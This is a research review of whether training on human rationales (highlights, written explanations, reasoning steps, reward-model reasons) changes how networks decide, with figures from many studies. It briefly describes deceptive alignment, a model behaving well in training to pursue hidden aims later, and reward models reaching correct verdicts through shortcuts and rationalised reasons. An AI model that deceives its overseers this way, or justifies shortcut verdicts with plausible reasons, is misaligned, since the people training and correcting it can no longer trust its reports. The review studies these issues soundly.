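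Other results also suggest that it matters which tokens are highlighted, though less consistently. With half of the reviews altered, a higher λ improved the flipped score when the highlights were human. DeBERTa relied less on punctuation to begin with. With 25% of reviews altered and a loss based on absolute differences, its flipped score was .51 without attention training, .52 with random tokens and .73 with human highlights, but the scores varied widely between runs. With a loss that only required chosen tokens to receive more attention than others, random tokens did slightly better than human highlights, at .74 against .71. With the squared-error loss, DeBERTa's scores for human and random tokens are identical in every condition, possibly because of a copying error, so they are not useful for the comparison.

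With 75% altered reviews, human highlights raised BERT's score without a cue by .28, but its SHAP agreement with people again barely changed, at 55% with highlights and 54% without. Because SHAP missed such a large change in behaviour, it cannot rule out smaller ones on the ordinary datasets. The claim that attention training does not change a model's decisions therefore needs support from other attribution methods.

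### Looking beyond the supervised layer

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) provided such support in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained a model related to RoBERTa on film-review snippets, 15 times for each method, and compared the supervised attention with several attributions that training had not supervised.

Supervising attention in the last layer raised its agreement with the highlights from 35.6% to 78.6%, on the same scale as before. Among the other measures, only ALTI showed a modest increase, from 59.0% to 64.5%. Attention rollout, which follows attention through all the layers, stayed at 27.9%. A version of DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the network to its final decision, went from 58.5% to 58.4%. The network could reduce the attention loss by changing its last layer while the earlier layers combined other words as before.

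F1 scores on reviews from other sources still improved slightly, from 91.0 to 93.1 on one set of film reviews and from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp. Much of the improvement came from having fewer bad runs, as in the experiments of Herrewijnen and colleagues.

Ferreira and colleagues then minimised the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss below a strict limit, instead of adding the two losses together. They also supervised attention rollout, which is harder to satisfy by changing only the last layer. Agreement with the highlights rose from 27.9% to 89.1% for rollout, and from 57.5% to 81.3% for a version of DecompX that leaves out the final decision step. Results from several methods suggested that the network had come to depend more on the highlighted words.

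It also became less accurate, with its F1 score falling from 94.4 to 91.1 on new snippets from the same source, from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp and from 91.2 to 89.2 on IMDb film reviews. This does not show that using human evidence is always harmful, because the limit was very strict and a weaker one might have done better. The highlights also came from a rule applied to people's ratings of phrases, not from annotators choosing the words that justified the label. But the result does contradict the assumption that a model that relies on marked words will generalise well. When Ferreira and colleagues compared individual models, agreement with the highlights did not predict accuracy on new kinds of review.

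Words outside the highlights are often useful evidence in an ordinary review, so a network that must ignore them loses information. In the reviews with planted punctuation, however, some unmarked text was misleading. Highlights should therefore help most on tasks where the rest of the input is likely to mislead the network.

### Selecting the evidence before answering

A more direct way to keep a network from using unmarked text is to hide that text. One part of the model, the extractor, selects a rationale, and another part, the predictor, answers from the selection alone. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) studied when human highlights make such a system more accurate.

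They first gave an ordinary BERT model only the text that people had highlighted. In MultiRC, the model must judge proposed answers to questions about long passages that contain many irrelevant sentences. Accuracy on this task rose from 68% to 74%. On FEVER, which tests claims against extracts from Wikipedia, accuracy stayed about the same. On e-SNLI, where the texts are only a sentence or two long, it fell.

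Leaving out evidence did more damage than including too much. On MultiRC, the advantage disappeared when the researchers randomly removed about 40% of the highlighted tokens, but adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. Some highlights also misled the model. BERT got about a quarter of the examples wrong when given only the highlighted text, but it got 27% of these right when given the full passage.

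On MultiRC, a system whose extractor learned to reproduce human highlights token by token was 67.0% accurate, compared with 68.1% for ordinary BERT. Carton and colleagues did better with an extractor that selected whole sentences and accepted more irrelevant text to miss less evidence. They also tagged the text as important or unimportant instead of hiding part of it. With these changes, accuracy reached 71.2% on MultiRC and rose from 90.2% to 91.5% on FEVER. A gain of 0.4 points on e-SNLI was not significant.

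These are the best results from dozens of variants, and the comparison did not include random highlights. Tagging is more accurate, but it gives up the main attraction of the approach. The predictor can still see all of the text and may base its answer on words that the extractor tagged as unimportant, so there is less assurance about its reasons.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested systems in which an extractor selects a rationale and a predictor sees only the selected text. They inserted distracting sentences, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable review of a beer. The predictor received these sentences only if the extractor selected them. Under the strongest attacks, performance in many cases fell by less than 10% for these systems, but by 11% to 27% for models that used the whole text.

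When distractor sentences were inserted into the text, extractors trained on human highlights lost 4 to 10 points more accuracy than extractors trained without human supervision. One possible reason is that the extractors learned from the highlights what relevant sentences usually look like, and the distractors imitated those sentences. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the inserted sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried". An annotator would reject that sentence because it is about someone else, but the highlights record only which sentences annotators chose, not why they would reject one like this.

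## Does learning to write human explanations reduce reliance on shortcuts?

A written explanation can give the reason that highlights leave out, such as that a sentence about Jason Bourne is irrelevant to whether Jennifer Lopez was married. Researchers hoped a network that learned to write such reasons would also use them to choose its answers.

### The e-SNLI dataset

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) adds a written explanation to each training pair in SNLI. Crowd workers saw a pair with its label, highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, and wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the explanation reads "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Because the workers already knew the label, their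 explanations justify it rather than record how they would have reached it.

The explanations had quality problems from the start. Workers had to redo the 11% that followed an empty template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]." In a sample of 1,000 explanations from the final dataset, the error rate was 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment, where workers often gave only part of the reason or repeated the hypothesis.

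*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that covers this work, presents explanations as a way to steer models away from spurious correlations. The main evidence for this hope is an experiment with networks that saw only the hypothesis, not the premise, and so could not judge how the two were related. One such network still got 66 of the first 100 test labels right. Another, trained to write explanations, got only 6.83 explanations right, counting partial credit. Explanations are hard for these networks even with the premise, but adding it improved the explanations much more than the labels. A similar network that saw both sentences wrote correct explanations 49.8% of the time, while the number of correct labels rose only to 80.

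A correct explanation is good evidence that a network has used the premise. It is weaker evidence of why the network chose its label, since a network can learn to choose labels and write explanations separately. When Camburu and colleagues added an explanation generator to InferSent, its average accuracy on SNLI hardly changed (84.01% to 83.96%). Among the first 100 test pairs, only 34.7% of the explanations that accompanied correct labels were correct. Without further training, the model's accuracy on MNLI rose from 57.0% to 57.2%, less than the variation between runs.

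Camburu and colleagues also tried a system in which one network wrote an explanation and a second network chose the label from the explanation alone. The best version explained 64.3% of pairs correctly, but label accuracy fell to 81.7%. They thought that, in return for the lower accuracy, the system gave more confidence that correct labels had the right reasons. However, a network that read only the human explanations could recover the label 96.8% of the time, because the wording usually reveals it. The first network could therefore choose a label by a shortcut and pass it on in a phrase such as "does not mean".

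Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020), in *LIREx*, illustrate how easily a model can argue for any label. Given a sentence about a man playing the drums, a generator asked to support "contradiction" wrote that he "isn't playing a musical instrument". They also point out that a label can have several good explanations, but e-SNLI has only one for each training pair. For example, a man standing on his motorbike is not a man sitting in a car, both because he is standing and because a motorbike is not a car. Their system generated an explanation for each label, selected the most plausible one and gave it to the classifier with the sentences. Accuracy rose by only 0.32 points, to 91.87%, although earlier attempts to use explanations for this task had mostly lowered it.

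### Six models and two tasks

Accuracy on SNLI is a poor measure of whether a model relies on shortcuts, because shortcuts work well on SNLI. Ross and colleagues trained more than 700 models to measure directly how learning to write explanations affects this reliance. They started from the base and large versions of BART and T5 and the medium and large versions of GPT-2. These six pretrained language models have 140 to 774 million weights, far fewer than current models. They trained some copies to output only the label and others to output the label followed by a human explanation.

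One task was natural language inference with the e-SNLI explanations, using 1,000 to 100,000 training examples. The other was commonsense question answering, using 1,000 to 7,598 training examples, with multiple-choice questions such as where you would get a dog if you do not have one. The researchers ran each inference experiment with five random seeds and each question-answering experiment with ten.

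They used HANS, a set of pairs that people had edited to change the label, and hard and easy subsets of the ordinary test data. They counted a feature as spurious if its z-statistic for some label exceeded 2, which gave 3,496 features in SNLI and 43 in the question-answering data. A test pair was hard if its spurious features pointed to the wrong label and easy if they pointed to the right one. They left out pairs with features pointing to both. For example, a pair containing "sleeping" could be hard if it is not a contradiction.

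With this method, the hard pairs come from the same source as the training data, so unfamiliar grammar cannot explain a low score, as it can on HANS. But few pairs qualify. The inference task had 333 hard pairs and 76 easy ones, so a change of two points on the hard subset is about seven pairs.

With little training data, explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust on natural language inference. With more data, explanations tended to hurt. Every model except BART-large got worse on at least some measures based on SNLI's own test set, and BART-base also got worse on HANS. The T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations at every training size, although T5-large narrowed its gap between easy and hard pairs with 5,000 or more examples.

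Results for question answering were less consistent. The large BART and GPT-2 models generally benefited, while the smaller ones and both T5 models tended to lose robustness with the full training set. Most improvements on the hard subset were no larger than their standard errors, which estimate how much an average would vary across repeated runs. Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations may matter less here because the data contain far fewer spurious features.

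Larger models generally gained more than smaller ones of the same family, or lost less. Size did not predict the effect across families. The T5 models were pretrained differently from the others, which may account for their results. The models ranged from 140 to 774 million weights, so it is hard to say whether the trend would continue in models hundreds of times larger.

The study does not establish why explanations did harm with more data. An explanation can add information that a thousand labels don't provide, but it adds less to a hundred thousand, and learning to write explanations may then compete with learning the task. In early trials, models did better when they also saw each example without its explanation, and the researchers suspected that training only on the longer outputs made models overfit to writing explanations.

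Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, also found that rationales sometimes lowered a model's performance and sometimes made it more reliable. Task difficulty drove both effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) cites a more favourable report, whose title states that "explanation-based finetuning makes models more robust to spurious cues".

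### Shuffled explanations

Ross and colleagues created a control with wrong explanations by shuffling the explanations among the pairs. The table shows accuracy after training on 1,000 labels, and the change in accuracy when four of the models also learned to write explanations. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Model | Hard pairs: labels only | Hard pairs: real | Hard pairs: shuffled | HANS: labels only | HANS: real | HANS: shuffled |
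|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 56.9 | +1.4 ± 0.5 | −4.4 ± 1.5 | 51.3 | +1.0 ± 0.6 | −0.2 ± 0.4 |
| BART-large | 73.8 | +2.0 ± 0.9 | −2.5 ± 1.6 | 50.2 | +0.4 ± 0.2 | +0.9 ± 0.5 |
| GPT2-medium | 47.6 | +3.6 ± 2.2 | 0.0 ± 3.1 | 52.7 | +1.4 ± 0.3 | +1.0 ± 0.6 |
| T5-large | 75.5 | −0.4 ± 1.1 | −2.6 ± 1.3 | 51.5 | −1.1 ± 0.2 | +3.0 ± 1.0 |

Real explanations raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard pairs and shuffled ones lowered it, but the standard errors are large for effects of this size. The evidence is firmer on the pairs that people had edited, where real explanations raised accuracy by 1.8 points and shuffled ones lowered it by 2.1, with standard errors below 0.5. Shuffled explanations also give the model something extra to predict, so that alone cannot explain the gain from real ones. In visual question answering, by contrast, random highlight maps worked as well as human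 ones.

However, if people's explanations nearly always reveal the label, and the three labels are equally common, a shuffled explanation argues for the wrong label about two times in three. The model had to learn, for example, to write "entailment" and then argue for contradiction, which could well disrupt what it had learned about the labels. Shuffling explanations only among pairs with the same label would show whether their details matter or just their agreement with the label. The researchers also ran this control only with 1,000 examples, so it cannot show whether the explanations' content caused the harm with more examples.

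The exception is HANS, where shuffled explanations did slightly better than real ones for BART-large. For T5-large, shuffled explanations raised accuracy by 3 points, while real ones lowered it by 1.1. All the models scored close to the 50% they would get from word overlap alone. This may be partly because Camburu and colleagues had asked workers to focus on the non-obvious elements and not on words that the hypothesis repeats from the premise. In HANS, the hypothesis consists entirely of repeated words, and the correct label depends on how they combine. Workers following these instructions would seldom have explained how repeated words combine.

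### Explaining why other answers are wrong

People had written several kinds of explanations for the question-answering task. Positive explanations give reasons why the correct answer is right, for example that you would get a dog at a pet store because it sells animals. Negative explanations give reasons why the other options are wrong, for example that a rug is a floor covering, not a pet shop. A third kind combines both in one paragraph.

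With BART-large and 1,000 examples, positive explanations raised accuracy on the hard questions from 49.0% to 51.2%, while negative ones lowered it to 45.3% and combined ones to 47.3%. This is surprising because negative explanations describe what should not count, which might be expected to make them especially useful against shortcuts. Ross and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps more when its topic is closer to the correct answer. A model that must define "park" and "rug" after answering "pet store" is mostly learning to write about the wrong options.

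The pattern was weaker in other models. GPT2-medium gained 0.9 points on the hard questions from positive explanations, 0.8 from negative ones and 2.1 from combined ones. Length may also have contributed, since negative explanations averaged 60 tokens and positive ones 29. When the researchers cut the longer kinds off at 96 tokens, the maximum for positive explanations, accuracy still fell. But this shortened only the longest explanations, so the average probably stayed well above 29.

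### The label came first

All of these models wrote the label before the explanation. Ross and colleagues chose this order because earlier work had found it gave better results. The explanation therefore could not help the model reach its answer during the test, so any benefit had to come through the shared weights.

The experiments therefore cannot show whether a model would rely less on shortcuts if it wrote a human-style explanation before answering. They also cannot show whether the explanations were faithful, because the researchers scored only the labels.

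Putting the label before the reasoning does not necessarily hurt accuracy. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) studied distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Models trained to write the reasoning after the label were more accurate than models trained to write it before, even though they did not need to write it during the test. The gain cannot come from reasoning at test time, so the text must have helped the models learn during training.

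### Reward models that give reasons

More recent work on supervising explanations concerns models that write their reasons before they decide, such as generative reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model favours answers for a bad reason, such as their bullet points, the language model will learn to produce bullet points. Older reward models output only a number, whereas generative reward models write reasons and then choose the better of two answers, so developers can supervise the reasons too.

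Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduced a measure called rationale consistency. They took 1,000 comparisons that human experts had explained and had a language model break each explanation into separate points. The reward model being tested lists its own reasons, and a second language model matches them with the human points. Each match gets a score from 0, if the reason misses the point or is too vague, to 1. A reason can match only one point, so a single broad remark cannot earn credit for several. Rationale consistency is

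RC = (1/N) Σₖ Sₖ / |Hₖ|

where N is the number of comparisons, Sₖ is the highest total score that any such matching gives for comparison k, and |Hₖ| is the number of human points.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer and gave four points: the first answer left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while the second left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose the second answer. But o3-mini praised its emoji and its heading, with the promise of fewer than 100 characters, and matched none of the experts' points. The larger model, o3, checked the length, noticed the missing name and matched three of the four points. Over the whole test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of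 the 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4, though low scores are partly to be expected because people can have different good reasons for the same preference.

Wang and colleagues then trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with a reward that multiplied two numbers. The first was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. The second was higher when more of the model's reasons matched the human points and when the matching reasons came earlier in the list. If there are four human points and the model's first and third reasons match, the second number is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16. For comparison, they trained the same models with outcome supervision, which rewarded only correct verdicts.

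| | Human points, same source as training | Human points, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Outcome supervision | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The table shows rationale consistency, not accuracy. The gains that Wang and colleagues report, 12.13% in-domain and 1.4% out-of-domain, are the differences in percentage points between its first and last rows. Training on reasons raised the measure it rewarded by a lot on similar data, but by very little on creative writing, where a different group of people had written the points and there were only 207 test cases. The difference from outcome supervision is larger, at 16.1 and 8.5 percentage points, because outcome supervision made the reasons worse, raising the share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%.

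Accuracy also improved. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements, the larger model scored 75.7% with outcome supervision and 82.0% with supervision of both. Language models trained by RLHF with these two versions as reward models scored 62.0 and 69.1 on creative writing, and 19.1 and 21.2 on hard prompts, where the confidence intervals overlapped.

Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons, citing a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The term usually refers more narrowly to a model that has its own aims and behaves well during training because it expects this to serve those aims later. A model that picks the right advertisement because of its emoji is right by luck, and nothing in the example suggests that it is concealing anything. The results are evidence about shortcuts and don't show how to detect or remove hidden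 aims.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) measures how often a reward model reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reference judgement favours one answer because it shows empathy, and the reward model picks the same answer because it uses a bulleted list. The paper defines spurious correctness as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons omit the factors that decided the reference judgement.

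The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, scoring 74.1% and 74.7%, but their rates of spurious correctness were 40.0% and 59.0%. Training a language model with either one increased the reward, but the language model's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

R-Align gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and another language model accepts the reasons, and 0 otherwise. For Qwen3-14B, outcome supervision raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 75.5% but also raised spurious correctness to 46.9%. R-Align reached 76.3% accuracy and reduced spurious correctness to 29.2%. A language model trained with the R-Align reward model averaged 61.7 on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and general ability, compared with 59.4 for one trained with the outcome-supervised reward model. R-Align had a similar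 average advantage with the smaller 8B reward model, but the resulting language model did worse on two tests of instruction following and conversation.

Lai and colleagues also measured how often a reward model got both the verdict and the reasons right. This predicted later performance much better than accuracy did. On HelpSteer3, its correlation with later performance was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. But the result comes from a handful of closely related models with accuracies between about 73% and 76%, and accuracy could hardly predict much over such a narrow range.

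Much of this supervision came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro rather than from people. It wrote the reference reasons, combining several people's comments for HelpSteer3, but for most of the training data it was given only the label and had to justify it. If there were no important differences, it was instructed to find minor factors, such as tone or formatting. References written this way are themselves rationalizations of a verdict. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the reasons on the tests, so its own rate of 5.6% on HelpSteer3, the lowest of any model, is hard to interpret. People checked the grading on 53 cases and mostly agreed with it, with an F1 score of 0.90. This supports the grading but does not show that the references were the right ones.

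### Does the verdict depend on the stated reasons?

In both studies, one model compared texts written by others. A reward model can score higher on this measure by judging answers for better reasons, or by learning what good reasons sound like. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a grader that sees only text cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from after-the-fact rationalization.

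Writing the reasons first allows them to influence the verdict but does not guarantee that they will. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model learned to write reasons like people's but gave verdicts inconsistent with them. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict removed the incentive for such inconsistency, but a model can still earn both rewards by choosing the winner through a shortcut and then listing the reasons an expert would give for that choice.

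The improvement on other tests is better evidence that the models' way of judging changed, because learning only to sound like an expert would not obviously improve a model's score on JudgeBench. This supports the claim that the models learned a better rule, but it does not show that they use the reasons they write to apply it, or that they needed human reasons to learn it.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging the Justification* that a model can improve without reference reasons. They argue that a reason can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it and rest on a false claim. Their method, DeCert, uses language models to check whether a judgement's claims about the two answers being compared are true, cover the important differences and support the verdict. When all the judgements sampled for a comparison had reached the correct verdict, they trained the reward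 model to prefer the best-supported judgement to the worst-supported one. Both had the same verdict, so the only differences the model could learn from these examples were in the justification.

Adding these examples made the verdicts less dependent on the order of the answers. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the share of cases that the reward model got right in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9%. Order is a bad reason for a verdict, much like the position of the stockings that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers examined, and no judge would cite it. The result is therefore better evidence of what drives the verdict than a comparison of texts would be. It also suggests that checking reasons against the evidence can provide some of the benefit expected from matching human reasons.

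Sun and colleagues also edited one of the two answers to change an important issue. A Llama model's reasons reflected the change in 64.5% of cases before DeCert training and 88.9% after it. This shows that the reasons respond to the evidence, but the verdict could still have another cause. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the reasons reflect how the model decides.

*JPO* (2026) reports a similar test of the decision itself, using models that predict criminal judgments. Legal experts changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of a drug or the severity of an injury. The trained model changed the legal article, charge or sentence in the expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% for ordinary supervised training and 43% for the pretrained model. This is evidence that the model's predictions depend on the right facts. *JPO* also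 takes it as evidence that the written reasoning drives the predictions, but the facts could affect them without passing through that reasoning.

The opposite test is to leave the evidence alone and change something irrelevant. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked language models to compare two summaries of a document, one written by a language model and one by an older program. The summaries carried true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels at all. Although the summaries stayed the same, both the models' verdicts and their explanations shifted towards the labels. A model might therefore call a summary fluent because of the name attached to it. The problem became much smaller when the models had to write down evidence for each criterion first and could not change it when choosing.

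Researchers can also intervene on the reasons. *RFEval* (2026) counts stated reasoning as having a causal influence if replacing it with different reasoning changes the reasoning that follows or the answer. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) alters the internal activity of 41 language-model judges and measures how their verdicts change. It also compares the depth in each network at which these changes affect the verdict with how much a small classifier gains by reading preferences from the internal activity. The two were almost unrelated across 39 judges (a correlation of 0.06), so finding good information inside a judge does not show where its verdict comes from. Researchers could make the same alterations to a reward model before and after training it on human reasons, to see whether its verdict on the advertisements had come to depend on the missing name and the character count or still depended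 on the emoji.

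## Does training on reasoning steps make a network reason by those steps?

A reward model can choose an advertisement by its emoji and then list an expert's reasons, because it can make the choice without using those reasons. Other tasks are harder to do without intermediate results. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers without first working out partial products, and a network may have the same difficulty. If training includes the partial products as well as the answers, using them could be the easiest way for the network to get the answers right. Worked steps should therefore be a favourable case for rationale supervision.

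Writing the steps down also lets a transformer compute more. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before producing the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) cites a proof that transformers of constant size can solve basic arithmetic problems by writing intermediate steps but not by producing the answer directly.

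### Parity with and without steps

Suppose each input is a string of eight bits, and the label says whether the number of 1s in four particular positions is odd or even. The network has to find out which positions count. If they are positions 1, 4, 6 and 7, the string 10110100 has three 1s in those positions, so its label is "odd". This is a parity problem, like the stairway light with two switches but larger.

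No single bit predicts the label. For example, half of the strings that begin with 1 are odd and half are even. Even three of the four relevant bits don't predict it, because the fourth can always reverse the answer. The data therefore meet Gardner and colleagues' criterion, and a network has no cue like a telltale word to exploit. But a network that has found three of the four positions still scores 50%, so partial progress doesn't improve its accuracy. There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

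The problem becomes easy when it is split into steps that each combine only two values. In the example, bits 1 and 4 contain an even number of 1s and bits 6 and 7 an odd number, so the total is odd. To learn the first step in a string of 32 bits, the network has to find the right pair of bits among 496 possible pairs, and the label for that step shows when it has found the right one.

Kim and Suzuki's proof shows how training picks out the pair. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of two bits is their product. The gradient for a step with label s then contains the average of s·a·b over the training examples, for every pair of bits a and b. This average is 1 for the right pair and close to 0 for the others, so a single update raises the weights on the right positions. When only the final answer has a label, the gradient hardly depends on which positions count. If M is the number of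 possible sets of positions, and F limits the size of the network's own gradients, then the variance of the training gradient across those sets is at most

F² / M

With M at 601 million, a very small error in the gradient can hide the difference.

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that when a simple recurrent network is trained with labels for the steps, the number of updates it needs grows polynomially with the number of bits. Without those labels, it does barely better than guessing unless the number of updates grows exponentially. They also proved that, given enough intermediate labels, such a network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions can't be learned efficiently by any algorithm without the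 labels.

Wies and colleagues showed that the error rate on the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, even if early mistakes carry over into later steps. With 16 relevant bits there are 15 steps, so an error rate of 0.1% per step gives at most 1.5% on the final answer. In their experiments, a transformer the size of BERT easily learned the 32-bit problem with step labels, but without the labels it had learned nothing after two million updates.

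Kim and Suzuki tested a one-layer transformer on 64-bit strings with 32 relevant bits. It never did better than guessing when it was trained only on final answers, or when it was trained on the steps but had to build each one on its own earlier steps, which were mostly wrong. It succeeded when training supplied the correct earlier steps, or when a filter blocked each level of steps until the previous level had become informative.

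After this training, the network does reason by the steps, since it computes each value from the two values below it. But a fixed part of the network already calculated the parity of two values, so the network had to learn only which positions to combine. Wies and colleagues' negative result for parity covers only training that uses all the data at every update, and they note that networks updated on samples of the data can learn parity from specially constructed starting weights. The final answers also contain enough information to identify the positions, since Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, can find them from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits. Step labels help because gradient descent is bad at extracting this information.

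This distinction between information and computation explains why a more recent theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than reinforcement learning from graded steps, if the data cover good solutions well enough. A pretrained model that already finds the right steps some of the time may meet this condition, but an untrained network on a parity problem does not.

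A network can be trained on reasoning steps without writing them out as text. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. Each digit of the product depends on many pairs of digits, which a running sum can summarise. When the network was also trained to predict this sum from its internal activity, it reached 99% accuracy, whereas a 12-layer model with ordinary training failed.

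### Correct answers with faulty steps

Mistakes matter less in mathematical word problems than in parity, because a solution can contain one and still end with the right number. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) measured how often this happens. They used a language model with 70 billion weights and GSM8K, a set of school problems with human-written solutions, to compare outcome supervision with process supervision, which also gives feedback on the steps.

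One copy of the model was trained to imitate human solutions. Another was given five worked examples, wrote its own solutions to the training problems and was trained on those that ended in the right answer. The two were about equally accurate, with 22.3% and 23.5% of final answers wrong. But among solutions with correct answers, human raters found a faulty step in 11.4% of those from the first model and 19.8% of those from the second. Raters disagreed so often that the plausible ranges for these figures overlap. The gap was wider when a reward model chose the best of 96 solutions. Faulty steps then appeared in 12.4% of the correct-answer solutions from the model trained only on outcomes, compared with 3.5% for a model that had imitated human solutions and used a reward model trained on human grades for each step.

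However, much of this benefit did not require human grades. When the imitation model used a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct, the figure was 4.4%. That reward model's scores agreed more closely with the human grades of the steps than with the labels it was trained on, though Uesato and colleagues thought this result might be specific to the dataset.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder competition problems and many more human grades. People graded 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or unclear. A reward model trained on these grades scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but if one drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

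Using this reward model to choose among many solutions solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than using a reward model trained on outcomes. On recent examinations in mathematics, physics and chemistry, choosing with the step-trained reward model solved 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained one and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Step labels again gave the best results, and labels based only on checking the final answer gave the worst, partly because they give full credit to solutions that are right by luck.

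These results show that a grader trained on steps chooses better solutions. They provide little evidence about how the solver reasons, because Lightman and colleagues did not train the solver on the grades. Uesato and colleagues did, but they measured whether the written steps were correct, not whether the solver used them to reach its answer.

### Larger problems than those in training

A pupil who has really learned long multiplication can use it on longer numbers. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3 could do the same. They trained it on about 1.8 million multiplications, up to sizes such as three digits by three. One version learned to write only the answer, and another learned to write out the whole procedure first in a "scratchpad". For 7 × 49, the procedure is to multiply 7 by 9, carry the 6, multiply 7 by 4, and so on. They did the same with logic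 puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list.

Trained with scratchpads, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of familiar sizes but failed completely on larger ones. Continuing to train it long after accuracy levelled off, at a cost of $40,000, did not help. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model was matching pieces of computations it had seen rather than learning operations it could combine freely.

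They also predicted which parts of an answer a model could get right without the full procedure. If H(Y) is the uncertainty about a digit Y of the answer and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know some part X of the input, the relative information gain is

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the gain for the last digit is 1. The first digit of the product is also strongly related to the first digits of the two numbers. The models learned these patterns with and without scratchpads. The last-digit rule holds for all numbers, so it is not spurious, but a model can use it without doing long multiplication.

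Despite this failure, worked steps can help some networks learn a more general procedure. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), several teams used scratchpads and special number formats to get transformers to handle problems two or three times longer than those in training, though not perfectly. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports much greater success with Mamba and LSTM networks, which process text in sequence with a fixed-size memory. After training on five-digit additions with written steps and repeated calls to an external tool, they added 1,000-digit numbers without error. They hardly generalised when either the steps or the tool was removed. Whether a network learns a procedure from its steps therefore depends a great deal on the kind of network and on what it can do with the text.

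### Mazes with the wrong traces

Testing whether the content of the steps matters requires a control with wrong rationales and a way to check every step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) had both in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 grid mazes, using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm.

A* scores each cell by adding the distance travelled to reach it to an estimate of the distance left, and always explores the cell with the lowest score next. The estimate counts the remaining rows and columns and ignores walls. Suppose the start is in column 1, row 3, and the goal is in column 2, row 5. The cell above the start scores 1 + 2 = 3 and the cell below it scores 1 + 4 = 5, so A* explores the upper one first. The trace records each cell that the algorithm adds to its list or finishes with, and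 the path follows the trace. Because the rules are exact, a program can check whether a trace is valid.

A model trained on 500,000 mazes with correct traces found a correct path in 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7% of those correct paths came with a valid trace. For a model trained on another type of maze, 81.1% of correct paths did. Valid traces were less common on harder problems. A model trained on mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens produced valid traces for 87.9% of its correct paths at those lengths, but only 51.8% in mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. One error among thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid, and such a trace could still have guided the path. But the model could evidently reach the goal without following A* exactly.

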